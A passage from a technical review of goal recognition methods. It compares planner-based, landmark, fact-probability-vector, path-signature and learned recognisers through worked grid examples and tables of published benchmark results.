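In the two-goal grid, after the agent takes three steps right, the lowest-cost plan for A that includes those steps has a cost of 5. The lowest-cost plan for A that avoids them has a cost of 7, because the agent has to leave the bottom row and come back. For B, both costs are 10. With $\beta = 1$, the likelihoods are 0.88 for A and 0.5 for B, so the probability of A is 0.64.

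The step-by-step calculation gave A a probability of 8/9 after the same three steps. The results differ because the two methods treat B differently. In the step-by-step calculation, a B-bound agent that chooses evenly at each junction starts with three steps right only one time in eight. The cost comparison uses only the lowest-cost plan that includes the observed steps and the lowest-cost plan that doesn't. For B, both cost 10, so the steps get a likelihood of 1/2, however many other low-cost plans there are. For the same reason, the cost comparison gives A a probability of 0.64 after the first step right and still 0.64 after the fifth, when the agent has reached A. Raising $\beta$ can't lift this probability above 2/3.

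A step up adds two steps to the best plan for A and none to the best plan for B, so the probability of A falls to 0.19.

The 2009 version, which allows only optimal plans, returns a set of goals instead of probabilities. After three steps to the right, it keeps both A and B. In benchmark tests, researchers usually run a fast variant that estimates the costs from simplified plans in which no action undoes anything.

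### Landmarks

Calling a planner twice for every candidate goal is slow. Pereira and colleagues avoid it by using landmarks, which are facts or actions that every plan for a goal must include. To test whether a fact is a landmark, a program deletes every action that could make the fact true and checks whether the goal is still reachable in the simplified model. If it isn't, the fact is a landmark. The program finds each goal's landmarks once, then only marks them as achieved as actions arrive. When it detects a landmark, it also marks those that must have come earlier, which partly makes up for hidden actions.

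Pereira and colleagues illustrate their two scoring rules with lettered blocks. The agent is building a stack that spells RED, BED or SAD from top to bottom, and the observer sees it lift E off A and put E on D. The goal completion heuristic averages the share of landmarks reached for each part of a goal. RED has four parts: R has nothing on it (1 of 1 landmarks reached), E is on D (3 of 3), R is on E (1 of 3) and D is on the table (1 of 3). RED scores 0.67, compared with 0.58 for SAD and 0.54 for BED.

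The uniqueness heuristic gives more weight to landmarks that fewer goals share. A landmark counts 1/3 if all three words need it, 1/2 if two do, and 1 if only one does. Each word's score is the weight of its landmarks reached so far divided by the weight of all its landmarks, which gives 0.58 for RED, 0.44 for SAD and 0.42 for BED.

RED is the right answer, but the two observed actions fit BED equally well. The best plans for both words are equally long and start with the same four actions, including the two observed. RED scores higher because R was free from the start, while B had D on top of it. If the agent had been building BED, the same observations would have produced the same scores and the wrong answer. With few observations, a landmark score therefore partly measures how close each goal already was when the agent began.

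Landmarks can also be too scarce to help. Wilken, Cohausz and colleagues (2024) point out in *Fact Probability Vector Based Goal Recognition* that the only landmarks on an open grid are the starting square and the goal. On the two-goal grid, both heuristics therefore score A and B equally after three steps right. The scores are equal even after a step up, which an agent taking shortest paths would never make on its way to A.

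### Fact probability vectors

Wilken and colleagues replace the yes-or-no landmark with a probability. For each goal $G$ they make a list $v$, with one entry per fact, of how likely a plan for that goal is to make the fact true at some point. A landmark would have probability 1. The score measures how much of the way to the goal the observed facts cover:

$$h(G) = \lVert v - s_0 \odot v \rVert - \lVert v - s_t \odot v \rVert$$

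Here $s_0$ marks the facts that were true at the start and $s_t$ marks those that have been true at any time so far. The product $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry, except that a fact with probability 0 counts as an error of 1 if the observer has seen it. The bars stand for Euclidean length.

On the two-goal grid, each of the six squares on the way to A has probability 1. For B, if the agent chooses evenly at each junction, the squares one, two and three steps to the right have probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. The table compares the resulting scores with those of the other methods.

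| Method | One step right | Three steps right | One step up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step by step, shortest paths only | A 0.67 | A 0.89 | A 0 |
| Cost difference, $\beta = 1$ | A 0.64 | A 0.64 | A 0.19 |
| Landmarks | tie | tie | tie |
| Fact probability vectors (scores) | A 0.24, B 0.06 | A 0.82, B 0.08 | A −0.21, B 0.06 |

The vector scores rank the goals correctly from the first step, and the top goal's lead grows with further steps. However, the scores aren't probabilities and don't measure how sure the observer should be. Like the step-by-step probabilities, they are based on the assumption that B-bound agents choose evenly, so they can be wrong if an agent has an unknown habit.

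Larger problems have too many plans to list, so Wilken and colleagues estimate the probabilities by sampling. For each goal, they sample ten sets of actions that could lead to it in the simplified model and count how often each action appears. Sampling more sets made no significant difference.

### Path signatures for continuous movement

A robot or game character moving through continuous space can take infinitely many routes to each goal. In *Real-time goal recognition using approximations in Euclidean space*, Tesch, Amado and Meneguzzi (2023) compute several near-optimal routes to each goal in advance. As the agent moves, they compare its positions with those on each stored route at the same times, and they choose the goal whose routes are closest on average.

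Tesch, Gavenski and colleagues (2026), in *Online Goal Recognition using Path Signature and Dynamic Time Warping*, compare path signatures instead of positions. A path signature is a list of numbers of fixed length that describes a path of any length. The first numbers are the net changes in each coordinate. The next ones record the order of the changes, for example

$$S^{xy} = \int (x_s - x_0)\, dy_s$$

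which adds up how far right the agent already was whenever it moved up. On the two-goal grid, going five right and then five up gives $S^{xy} = 25$, while going five up and then five right gives 0, although both paths end at B.

Their program builds a tree from the signatures of every initial segment of every route, merges nearly identical branches, and compares the agent's signature so far with each branch. A branch at distance $d$ scores $1 - e^{-1/d^2}$, which is 0.63 for $d = 1$ and 0.22 for $d = 2$, and each goal gets the score of its highest-scoring branch. A slower version first applies dynamic time warping, which stretches or compresses time to line up two paths travelled at different speeds.

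Taking the best branch discards the same evidence as the cost comparison does. If one stored route to B starts with three steps right, an agent that has taken those steps matches A and B perfectly, so the two goals tie. A full path signature is unique to its path, but the tests used only the first two levels, which different paths can share. For example, right-up-up-right and up-right-right-up have the same first two levels.

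### The benchmark and its accuracy score

Ramírez and Geffner published test problems from six planning domains. Pereira and colleagues added larger problems and nine more domains. Some involve movement, such as Sokoban, where an agent pushes boxes around a walled grid, and Ferry, where a boat carries one car at a time. Others cover stacking blocks, delivering parcels, breaking into servers or cooking. Depending on the domain, problems average 2 to 20 candidate goals, and full plans average 5 to 52 actions.

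The observer sees 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or all of the agent's actions. At 10%, it sees an average of 1 action in the smallest domain, 1.8 in Blocks-World and 5.7 in the domain with the longest plans. The missing actions can come from anywhere in the plan.

Pereira and colleagues count an answer as accurate if the true goal is among the goals returned. A method that returned every candidate would always score 100%, so accuracy means little without the number of goals returned. One rival method came close to this in a domain about dock robots. With 10% of the actions observed, it returned an average of 6.4 out of 7.25 candidates and scored 92.8%.

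The table averages Pereira and colleagues' results with 10% of actions observed over their 15 domains, weighted equally. The fourth column divides accuracy by the number of goals returned, as *The More the Merrier?!* (Gusmao, Pereira and Meneguzzi, 2020) does. This is roughly the chance of naming the true goal if the observer must pick one of the returned goals. A pure guess would be right about 16% of the time.

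| Method | Accuracy | Goals returned | Accuracy ÷ goals | Time per problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal completion, top score only | 57.7% | 1.42 | 41% | 0.3 s |
| Uniqueness, top score only | 54.4% | 1.28 | 43% | 0.3 s |
| Goal completion, within 20 points of the top | 93.0% | 4.21 | 22% | 0.3 s |
| Ramírez and Geffner 2009 (fast variant) | 93.3% | 3.49 | 27% | 1.1 s |
| Ramírez and Geffner 2010 | 70.2% | 3.08 | 23% | 548 s |

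The landmark heuristics have the lowest accuracy but score best when the measure also accounts for how many goals a method returns, so the better choice depends on what the observer needs. A guard who can watch four doors would prefer the 2009 method, which rarely leaves out the right door. A kitchen robot that has to fetch one ingredient would do better with the landmark heuristics, though it would still be wrong more often than right.

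The averages also combine very different results across domains. In Blocks-World, with an average of 1.8 actions shown and 20 candidate goals, goal completion returned little more than one goal and included the true goal 40% of the time. In the campus domain, with 1 action shown and 2 candidates, it included the true goal 93% of the time.

The figures for the 2010 method mostly reflect its running time. Pereira and colleagues stopped each problem after 20 minutes, and in three domains the average time exceeded that limit when 10% of the actions were shown. In Sokoban, the method's accuracy fell from 71% with 10% of the actions shown to 29% with all of them. Seeing more actions should not make a correct calculation less accurate, but it does make the planning problem harder. Pereira and colleagues also required a planner that finds an optimal plan, and one that accepts slightly worse plans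 would finish more often. The benchmark therefore can't show how accurate the method would be with few actions shown and enough time.

Gusmao and colleagues tested whether the landmark heuristics fail at low observability because the program finds too few landmarks. They ran five extraction algorithms on 14 of the domains. The one that Pereira and colleagues used finds an average of 18.8 landmarks per problem, while an exhaustive search finds 36.9. The exhaustive search raised the accuracy of the goal completion heuristic only from 61% to 63% when the observer saw 10% of the actions, and from 77% to 84% at 30%. The highest accuracy at 10% was 67%, from an algorithm that found an average of 20.6 landmarks. Extra landmarks don't help to tell the candidate goals apart if every goal requires them.

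### Scattered actions and early ones

Actions drawn at random often include some from the end of the plan. If 3 actions are drawn from a plan of 24, the chance that at least one comes from the last quarter is about 60%. A robot that has to recognise the goal in time to help, however, sees only the beginning of the plan.

Wilken and colleagues tested early recognition on 15 domains, revealing each plan one action at a time. They measured precision, which is 1 divided by the number of goals returned if the true goal is among them, and 0 otherwise. They compared their own method with a landmark-based method, the fast 2009 variant and a cost-difference method by Masters and Sardiña. The running times cover ten steps with ten candidate goals.

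| Method | First 20% | First 30% | First 50% | Whole plan | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact probability vectors | 0.49 | 0.59 | 0.72 | 0.94 | 0.7 s |
| Ramírez and Geffner 2009 | 0.43 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.86 | 54 s |
| Masters and Sardiña | 0.43 | 0.49 | 0.63 | 0.81 | 174 s |
| Landmarks | 0.35 | 0.43 | 0.59 | 0.90 | 2.8 s |

After the first 10% of the plan, precision was 0.38 for fact probability vectors, 0.35 for Masters and Sardiña's method and 0.32 for the 2009 method. The vectors' lead is small at that point and doesn't hold in every domain. In Blocks-World they reached 0.13, where a random guess among 20 goals would get 0.05. In Sokoban they reached 0.08, which is worse than a random guess among about seven goals.

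The landmark method's deficit may come partly from how Wilken and colleagues implemented it. With the whole plan visible in Blocks-World, their version has a precision of only 0.27, while Pereira and colleagues report perfect accuracy with an average of 1.09 goals returned. The safest comparison between scattered and early actions therefore uses domains where the two versions agree when the whole plan is visible. The next table covers four such domains at the 30% level. Its scattered-action figures for goal completion and the 2009 method are Pereira and colleagues' accuracy divided by the number of goals returned, which tends to understate precision.

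| Domain | Landmarks, scattered | Landmarks, first 30% | 2009 method, scattered | 2009 method, first 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistics | 0.67 | 0.42 | 0.71 | 0.58 |
| Miconic (a lift) | 0.88 | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.59 |
| Ferry | 0.77 | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.73 |
| Zeno-Travel (flights) | 0.64 | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.38 |

The landmark method does worse with early actions in all four domains. This makes sense because a late landmark lets the program mark as achieved everything that must have come before it, while an early one implies little about what comes next. The 2009 method's results drop less, and in Ferry they improve. So a landmark result at "30% observability" is a poor guide to how the method will do after observing the first 30% of a plan.

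The tests of continuous movement also reveal the path from the start. They use maps from the video game StarCraft, with eight points on each map. A simulated robot drives from one point to another, and the observer has to choose its destination from the other seven. The observer sees the robot at six moments, spaced evenly from one seventh of the way to six sevenths. Tesch and colleagues (2026) report precision averaged over those moments on 18 maps.

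| Method | Precision | Time while observing | Time beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mirroring (new plans at every observation) | 38.7% | 12,000 s | 2,900 s |
| Stored routes, compared by position | 47.9% | 0.04 s | 170 s |
| Path signatures | 50.7% | 0.03 s | 330 s |
| Path signatures with time warping | 53.6% | 20.5 s | 280 s |

Precision varied between maps with a standard deviation of 7 to 9 points, so the last three methods are hard to tell apart. Time warping had no advantage one seventh of the way along the path, which Tesch and colleagues attribute to the path being too short to give a reliable signature. They also report accuracies of 85% to 87% for all four methods, well above the rate of about half at which the methods were right. Those figures match a count that also treats each correctly rejected wrong goal as a success. With seven candidates, guessing would score about 76% on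 that count.

The signatures had a smaller advantage on planning problems with discrete states, where each state is a list of true and false facts and has no geometry for a signature to describe. Their precision was 52%, compared with 49% for stored routes and 45% for landmarks.

### What the observer gets for free

In all of these benchmark problems, the observer knows the initial state, and the list of candidate goals includes the true one. In the planning domains, the observer also has an exact model of what each action requires and changes. In their 2023 paper, Tesch and colleagues explicitly add the assumptions that the agent pursues a single goal, doesn't change its mind and prefers the most efficient route.

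The StarCraft tests relax the requirement for a correct model a little. The simulated robot minimises its travel time and has a limited turning speed. The observer's stored routes come from a program that looks for short paths around the walls and smooths them into curves, so they never match the robot's movement exactly. With one stored route per goal, the observer's precision was 41.6%, about the same as the 41.1% of mirroring, which ran a full motion planner repeatedly. With 20 routes per goal, the observer's precision rose to 49.8%, so leaving out a whole route evidently matters more than small errors in how the robot takes a corner.

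Larger errors in the model can mislead the observer. Suppose a wall on the two-goal grid blocks upward moves from the first three squares of the bottom row. An agent bound for B now has to start with three steps right, just like one bound for A, so those steps don't help distinguish the goals. An observer whose model lacks the wall still gives A a probability of 0.64. Model errors can also produce false landmarks. If a building has a second door that the observer doesn't know about, the observer treats the first door as a landmark for every goal inside and gives an agent that uses the second door no credit for entering. Pereira and Meneguzzi extended landmark recognition to incomplete models in 2018, and Gusmao and colleagues list such models as the next setting in which to compare extraction algorithms.

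Pereira and colleagues tested the effect of false observations by adding two random actions to each observation sequence in four domains. In one of them, where an agent carries keys to locked squares, Ramírez and Geffner's 2010 method was 9% accurate with a quarter of the real actions shown, compared with 12% for guessing and 59% for goal completion, a landmark heuristic. Ramírez and Geffner's methods look for plans that include every observed action, so a false one forces a detour or leaves the planner with no plan. A false action matters less to a landmark heuristic unless it happens to match some goal's landmark. Even so, goal completion's accuracy fell to 11% in the kitchen domain, where the observer saw 2.5 actions on average, 2 of them false.

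An incomplete list of goals is harder to notice, since a method that ranks the candidates always puts one first. Suppose the grid extends to the left of the start, and the agent first steps that way, towards a goal that isn't on the list. The step makes the route to either A or B two steps longer, so both get a likelihood of 0.12. Bayes' rule then turns these into probabilities of 1/2 each, which don't show that the step fits both goals poorly. An observer could see this by checking the likelihoods before normalising them.

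That check fails when the missing goal lies in the same direction as a listed one, like the third goal at (8,0) in the earlier example. An agent heading there also starts with three steps to the right. Those steps have a likelihood of 0.88 under A, so the observer has no reason to suspect that a goal is missing.

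## Tests of recognisers that learn how each goal is pursued

Planner-based methods need someone to write down exactly what every action requires and changes. Other recognisers learn from experience instead, by practising reaching each goal in a simulator, studying recognition problems with known answers, or copying agents whose goals they already know. A recogniser can learn to reach a goal efficiently through practice, but it needs examples of real behaviour to learn an agent's habits.

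### One value table per goal

*Goal Recognition as Reinforcement Learning* (Amado, Mirsky and Meneguzzi, 2022) uses Q-learning, a standard method in which a program estimates the value of each action by trial and error. The program practises each candidate goal separately, and receives a reward of 100 for reaching the goal and nothing otherwise. After 500 attempts it has a table with a value for every action in every state. Policies trained for 500, 10,000 and 30,000 attempts produced plans whose lengths differed by only about 5%, and longer training sometimes gave a worse plan.

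The program turns each table into a policy by making an action's probability proportional to its value, instead of raising it exponentially as noisily rational choice does. It can then score a trajectory in three ways:

- Accumulated utility adds up the values of the observed actions, and the goal with the highest total wins.
- Policy divergence measures how far the observed actions are from the goal's policy. In its usual form it adds up $-\ln \pi_G(a \mid s)$, which ranks goals exactly as Bayes' rule does with an even prior.
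- Divergence point finds the first observed action that the goal's policy gives a probability of 0.1 or less. The goal for which this happens latest wins.

(The formula that Amado and colleagues print for policy divergence takes it in the other direction, which gives $p \ln p$ for an observed action of probability $p$. That rewards more probable actions only while $p$ is below about 0.37.)

These scores give different results on the two-goal grid. Suppose the tables are fully learned, the grid is open on all sides and $\gamma = 0.9$, as in the experiments. A first step right has a utility of 65.6 for A and 38.7 for B, and a first step up has a utility of 53.1 for A and 38.7 for B. Accumulated utility is therefore higher for A after either step, because A is nearer. If the agent walks straight up towards B, A scores higher for three steps, the goals tie at the fourth, and B scores higher only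 at the fifth. Policy divergence ranks the goals correctly from the first step, but by a small margin. A step right has a probability of 0.29 under A and 0.28 under B, which would raise the probability of A from 0.5 to just 0.51. The goals tie on divergence point, because no move has a probability below 0.22 under either goal.

Amado and colleagues tested the scores on block stacking, the Tower of Hanoi and a grid, with ten problems in each and four deliberately similar goals per problem. Full plans averaged 8 to 12 actions, and the hidden actions could come from anywhere in the plan. In the noisy tests, the agent took two wrong actions and then needed two more to recover. The table gives F-scores averaged over the three domains. An F-score combines precision (the share of returned goals that are correct) with recall (how often the true goal is among those returned). The last column gives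 the results for Ramírez and Geffner's cost-difference method.

| Share of trajectory shown | Accumulated utility | Policy divergence | Divergence point | Planner-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.47 |
| 30% | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.62 |
| 50% | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.67 |
| 100% | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.78 |
| 50%, noisy | 0.78 | 0.57 | 0.74 | 0.67 |
| 100%, noisy | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.76 | 0.78 |

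The planner-based method scores lower mainly because it returns several goals tied for most likely. In the Tower of Hanoi, with 10% of the trajectory observed, it always included the true goal, but its precision was 0.29, little better than the 0.25 it would get by returning all four candidates.

The comparison also gives the learned methods more information, because they receive states as well as actions. A single state from the middle of a block-stacking plan shows everything the agent has built so far. When Amado and colleagues gave accumulated utility only the actions, it still beat the planner on everything except recall in the two puzzles. On the grid, its precision fell to 0.23, since a given move is optimal from about half the squares. The planner also did best on the grid when half the actions were hidden and the agent made mistakes, scoring 0.75 while no learned method exceeded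 0.50.

This method does not need a written model of the actions, but it still assumes that the agent behaves like an efficient learner with the same reward. An agent with an unusual habit is as hard for it to handle as for a planner.

### Learning from solved recognition problems

In *Goal Recognition as a Deep Learning Task*, Chiari, Gerevini and colleagues (2022) train a neural network on plans whose goals are known. Their system, GRNet, takes only the names of the observed actions as input and doesn't need the starting state. For every fact that could be part of a goal, it estimates how likely the agent's goal is to include it. It then scores each candidate goal by adding up the estimates for its facts.

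In one example, the agent picks up block C, puts it on B and picks up F. One candidate goal is to have C on B and F on C. The network scores these facts 1.000 and 0.017, for a total of 1.017, while the other candidate, a stack of G, H and F, totals 0.003. The correct goal scores higher, but almost all of its score comes from C being on B, which the agent has already achieved. If the observation ended earlier, the network would have much less evidence. Summing the scores could also favour goals with many facts when the network gives every fact a low score, since ten facts at 0.2 each outscore four at 0.4 each.

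GRNet can score any new goal made up of facts it was trained on, without more training. Chiari and colleagues report that it was faster and more accurate than the landmark method of Pereira and colleagues in six planning domains. They generated its training data with a planner that produced up to four imperfect plans per problem, so the network learned how that planner behaves. Someone had to write a model of the actions for the planner, but the observer doesn't need that model when watching the agent.

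### Learning from demonstrations

Recognising the goal of the walker who always goes through the park requires a different kind of training. GRAIL, which Elhadad and colleagues built for such cases, learns a separate policy for each goal from recorded trajectories of agents pursuing it. They tried three learning methods. Behavioural cloning learns to predict the demonstrator's action in each state, without acting in the environment during training. Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) trains the policy against a second network, which is trained to distinguish the policy's behaviour from the demonstrator's. Adversarial IRL works similarly but also infers a reward function, which the recogniser does not use.

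To recognise a goal, the program compares each observed action with the one that each goal's policy predicts for the same state. If the observer sees $T$ actions, a goal's score is

$$-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \lVert \pi_G(s_t) - a_t \rVert^2$$

and the highest score wins. For a robot arm, a predicted movement of (0.5, 0) and an observed one of (0.4, 0.1) add an error of 0.02. The score is quick to compute but, like the scores from fact probability vectors, it isn't a probability.

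Elhadad and colleagues turned the park example into a test with two goals, one to the northeast and one to the southeast. The simulated agent always went north first to reach the northeast goal and east first to reach the southeast one. After the first 20% to 40% of a trajectory, all three versions of GRAIL identified the goal every time. Amado and colleagues' Q-learning method had an F-score of 0.3 to 0.5, about the same as guessing, because the agent's eastward steps were equally good for both goals.

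This is the clearest evidence that demonstrations can replace prior knowledge of an agent's habit. It is also an easy case, because the habit makes the agent's first move depend on its goal. If the agent had gone east first on both routes, the observer would have learned from the demonstrations that the first few steps did not indicate the goal.

A second test used two, four or six goals on the same small grid. Some agents took shortest paths, while others turned left and right before acting, which wasted time without changing the route. Elhadad and colleagues trained GRAIL on seven trajectories per goal and tested it on three more. The table gives F-scores and leaves out adversarial IRL, which scored slightly below GAIL in every case.

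| Goals | Share shown | Efficient: Q-learning | Efficient: cloning | Efficient: GAIL | Turning: Q-learning | Turning: cloning | Turning: GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10% | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.57 |
| 2 | 20% | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.79 |
| 2 | 30% | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| 4 | 10% | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.46 | 0.59 | 0.51 |
| 4 | 20% | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
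| 4 | 30% | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| 6 | 10% | 0.51 | 0.37 | 0.58 | 0.31 | 0.42 | 0.47 |
| 6 | 20% | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.85 | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.71 |
| 6 | 30% | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.92 | 0.57 | 0.84 | 0.79 |

When the agent is efficient, Q-learning beats cloning in every row. This makes sense because Q-learning already has roughly the right model of such an agent and can be trained for as long as needed, while cloning has seven examples. When the agent wastes time turning, cloning usually does better. For example, with six goals and 30% of the trajectory shown, cloning scores 0.84 and Q-learning 0.57.

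Many of the smaller differences could be chance, since each score averages only ten runs. Even for that largest gap, the 95% confidence intervals given by Elhadad and colleagues overlap slightly, at 0.71 to 0.96 for cloning and 0.38 to 0.76 for Q-learning. No method does well on a very short observation when there are many goals. With six goals and 10% shown, the best score is 0.58 for efficient agents and 0.47 for turning ones.

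The last test used a simulated robot arm with four possible targets, and the observer saw just 2% of each movement. The test compared GRAIL with DRACO, which extends the Q-learning approach to continuous movement by training a neural network for each goal. Cloning from 150 demonstrations per target did best at every level of random noise in the arm's movements, and GRAIL's advantage over DRACO reached about 0.4 in F-score. For movements without added noise, the paper's introduction reports that GRAIL matched DRACO or did slightly worse, but its results section reports that all three versions of GRAIL did much better.

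An advantage for GRAIL on clean movements would not be surprising, because it had learned from the same arm it was watching. DRACO built its policies with a different learning algorithm from the one that had trained the arm, and two near-optimal policies can still move an arm differently.

### New goals from one example

GRAIL needs demonstrations and a new policy for each goal added to the list. In *ODGR*, Shamir, Elhadad and colleagues (2024) illustrate a changing list of goals with an observer who wants to know which town a conference visitor is heading for on a day off, then which attraction, then which room of the museum. They learned value tables for a few base goals and combined them into tables for new goals, giving more weight to base goals near the new one.

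Fixed weights can produce a table that favours moving away from the goal. Suppose a corridor has squares numbered 0 to 10, with base goals at 0 and 10 and a new goal at 7. The base goal at 10 is nearer to the new goal, so it gets more weight, and the table may rate moving right as the best action for an agent at 9, even though its goal is to the left.

Shamir and Mirsky (2025), in *GRAML*, avoid building a policy for each new goal. They train a network to turn a trajectory into a list of numbers $v$, so that trajectories towards the same goal get similar lists even when they follow different routes. The similarity of two trajectories is

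$$e^{-\sum_i |v_i - v'_i|}$$

which is 1 for identical lists, 0.90 when the differences add up to 0.1, and 0.37 when they add up to 1. The network learns from pairs of trajectories towards base goals, with a label saying whether the two goals are the same. To add a new goal, the observer needs only one example of an agent reaching it. The program cuts the example to the same length as the observed trajectory before comparing them, which Shamir and Mirsky found improved accuracy.

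The tests compared GRAML with Q-learning on grids and with DRACO in mazes. In the other two environments, they compared it with a version of DRACO that uses one policy for all goals. Each cell of the table gives GRAML's accuracy first and the other method's second. Problems had three to nine candidate goals.

| Environment | First 30% | First 70% | Scattered 30% | Whole trajectory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
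| Grids | 0.35 / 0.40 | 0.55 / 0.58 | 0.63 / 0.66 | 0.82 / 0.90 |
| Mazes | 0.51 / 0.50 | 0.83 / 0.82 | 0.75 / 0.81 | 0.80 / 0.84 |
| Parking a car | 0.43 / 0.42 | 0.76 / 0.54 | 0.84 / 0.55 | 0.89 / 0.71 |
| Robot arm | 0.45 / 0.35 | 0.82 / 0.79 | 0.83 / 0.82 | 0.92 / 0.95 |

GRAML is about as accurate as its rivals, and much more accurate at parking. Accuracy varies more with which steps are observed than with which recogniser is used. Averaged over the four environments, GRAML identifies the correct goal 44% of the time from the first 30% of a trajectory, 74% from the first 70%, and 76% when 30% of the steps are drawn from the whole trajectory. Learned recognisers therefore depend on late steps, as the landmark methods did.

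GRAML's main advantage is speed. For five new parking goals, DRACO needed ten hours of training, while GRAML took 36 seconds to generate its own examples. Its accuracy fell as the number of candidate goals rose, and improved when the network had trained on more base goals. Shamir and Mirsky warn that GRAML may fail for goals unlike any of the base goals.

Elhadad, Morrissey and Mirsky (2026), in *General Dynamic Goal Recognition using Goal-Conditioned and Meta Reinforcement Learning*, extend the problem to surroundings that also change. For a robot arm in a fixed setting, they trained a single, general policy that takes the goal as an input. This took about 1,400 rounds, compared with 400 for a policy that handles one goal, so the general policy needs less training than separate policies when there are four or more goals. Given 10% of a movement, it recognised every goal correctly, even when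 some actions were random.

The recogniser for changing surroundings used a policy trained on many small mazes so that it could adapt quickly to a new one. It then practised for 500 rounds in a larger maze. With two or three candidate goals and 1% of the trajectory shown, its F-score was 0.90, against 0.40 for DRACO, which had trained from scratch for 1,000 rounds. At 3% the scores were 1.00 and 0.90. Each figure comes from ten problems, so the difference at 3% is a single problem. On a simple grid with two goals and 10% shown, DRACO scored 1.00 and the adapted recogniser 0.90. Practice in related places mainly saves training time, and the recogniser still has to practise in the new place before it can recognise goals there.

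### Misjudging the agent's ability

These methods all attribute differences in behaviour to the goal, but behaviour also depends on the agent's ability. *Beyond Goal Recognition* (Mantik, Dann and colleagues, 2025) shows this with a treasure hunt in which an agent wants one of two gems. Each gem can be reached by a short route past monsters or a longer, safe one. A low-ability agent gets past a monster half the time, and a high-ability agent about 91% of the time.

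Mantik and colleagues learned a policy for each combination of goal and ability. They compared an observer who considers all four combinations with observers who assume one level of ability. The table gives the average probability that each observer assigns to the true goal.

| What the observer assumes | Low-ability agent | High-ability agent |
|---|---|---|
| The correct ability | 0.90 | 0.64 |
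| The wrong ability | 0.24 | 0.30 |
| Either ability is possible | 0.81 | 0.50 |

An observer that assumes the wrong ability favours the wrong gem, probably because a cautious detour to one gem looks like an able agent's direct route to the other. Considering both abilities solves the problem for the low-ability agent. For the high-ability agent, the most probable combination of goal and ability is the correct one, at 0.39, and Mantik and colleagues count this as a success. But the two gems are tied when the probabilities are added up by goal, so considering both abilities prevents a confident mistake in this case but doesn't identify the goal.

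Another test measured how quickly an observer can infer ability and preferences in a game about collecting and crafting items. For about the first 20 steps, low-ability agents looked like high-ability ones, because both began by gathering materials. For about the first 30 steps, an agent with a weak preference, valuing one item at 0.7 and another at 0.3, seemed to have a strong one, because it also fetched its favourite first. The observer inferred the preference correctly only around step 50.

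In a further test, some agents couldn't tell wood from grass, although one was valuable and the other harmful. The observer correctly inferred that they couldn't tell the two apart, but it also became confident about which one was valuable, even though the agents' behaviour should not have revealed this. Mantik and colleagues attribute this confidence to small accidental differences between the trained policies. The agents and the observer came from separate training runs, so a learned model can apparently treat a quirk of training as evidence about the agent.

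### Why a good trajectory model can give a bad goal posterior

Most of these systems first learn to predict behaviour and then use the predictions to infer goals. Gaurav and Ziebart (2019), in *Discriminatively Learning Inverse Optimal Control Models for Predicting Human Intentions*, argue that the two tasks can conflict. Bayes' rule gives the right answer when the observer knows the true probability of each trajectory under each goal. If the observer must estimate these probabilities from limited data, a model can predict trajectories well but distinguish goals poorly.

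For example, suppose people move fast with probability 0.9 whatever their goal. They step right with probability 0.6 if they want A and 0.4 if they want B. One model captures the speed but treats both directions as equally likely, and another captures the directions but treats fast and slow as equally likely. The observer sees one fast step to the right.

| | Probability of the step if A | Probability of the step if B | Resulting probability of A |
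|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 0.54 | 0.36 | 0.60 |
| Model that captures speed | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| Model that captures direction | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.60 |

The first model predicts the step much more accurately under both goals, but it provides no information about which goal the agent has. The second gives the correct probability for A. A flexible model with enough data would learn both speed and direction. With little data or few adjustable parameters, training for accurate trajectories can favour the first model.

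Gaurav and Ziebart start from maximum-entropy IRL, which assumes that a trajectory's probability rises exponentially with its total reward. The usual training adjusts the reward parameters to make the demonstrated trajectories as probable as possible. They adjust them instead to make the demonstrators' true goals as probable as possible, given only part of each trajectory. With fixed priors, the direction of each adjustment is

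$$\nabla \ln P(G \mid O) = \nabla \ln P(O \mid G) - \sum_{G'} P(G' \mid O)\, \nabla \ln P(O \mid G')$$

The first term makes the observed movement more probable under the true goal. The second subtracts the average effect over all the goals, weighted by the model's current probability for each. An adjustment that makes the movement more probable by the same factor under every goal therefore cancels out. In the example, learning that people move fast multiplies both likelihoods by 1.8, so this kind of training doesn't make that adjustment. The training can settle on a solution that isn't the best one, but starting from the parameters that the usual training finds should at least avoid ending up worse on the training data.

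They tested this on people steering a robot's arm towards hanging balls, and on videos of everyday actions such as reaching and pouring. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions after different fractions of the movement.

| Task and training | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balls: nearest ball | 21.4 | 28.6 | 58.6 | 100 |
| Balls: trained on trajectories | 28.6 | 28.6 | 64.3 | 100 |
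| Balls: trained on goals | 28.6 | 35.7 | 92.8 | 100 |
| Everyday actions: trained on trajectories | 80.9 | 82.5 | 84.1 | 90.4 |
| Everyday actions: trained on goals | 81.8 | 86.4 | 90.1 | 100 |

Training on goals helps most in the middle of a movement. When the recogniser has seen only the first 20%, the training makes no difference for the balls and a difference of less than one percentage point for the everyday actions, so it does little for an observer with a very short trajectory. Nearly all the percentages for the balls are multiples of 1/14. If they come from only 14 test movements, the large gap at 60% is 13 correct predictions against 9, and the gap at 40% is one correct prediction.

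### Whose demonstrations the observer has

These methods learn from demonstrations labelled with their goals, so they can work despite Armstrong and Mindermann's result that behaviour alone can't separate goals from planning flaws. A policy learned from people known to be going to the grocery includes their habits and mistakes, and the observer never has to tell the two apart. But someone has to supply the labels, and the observed person has to resemble the people in the demonstrations.

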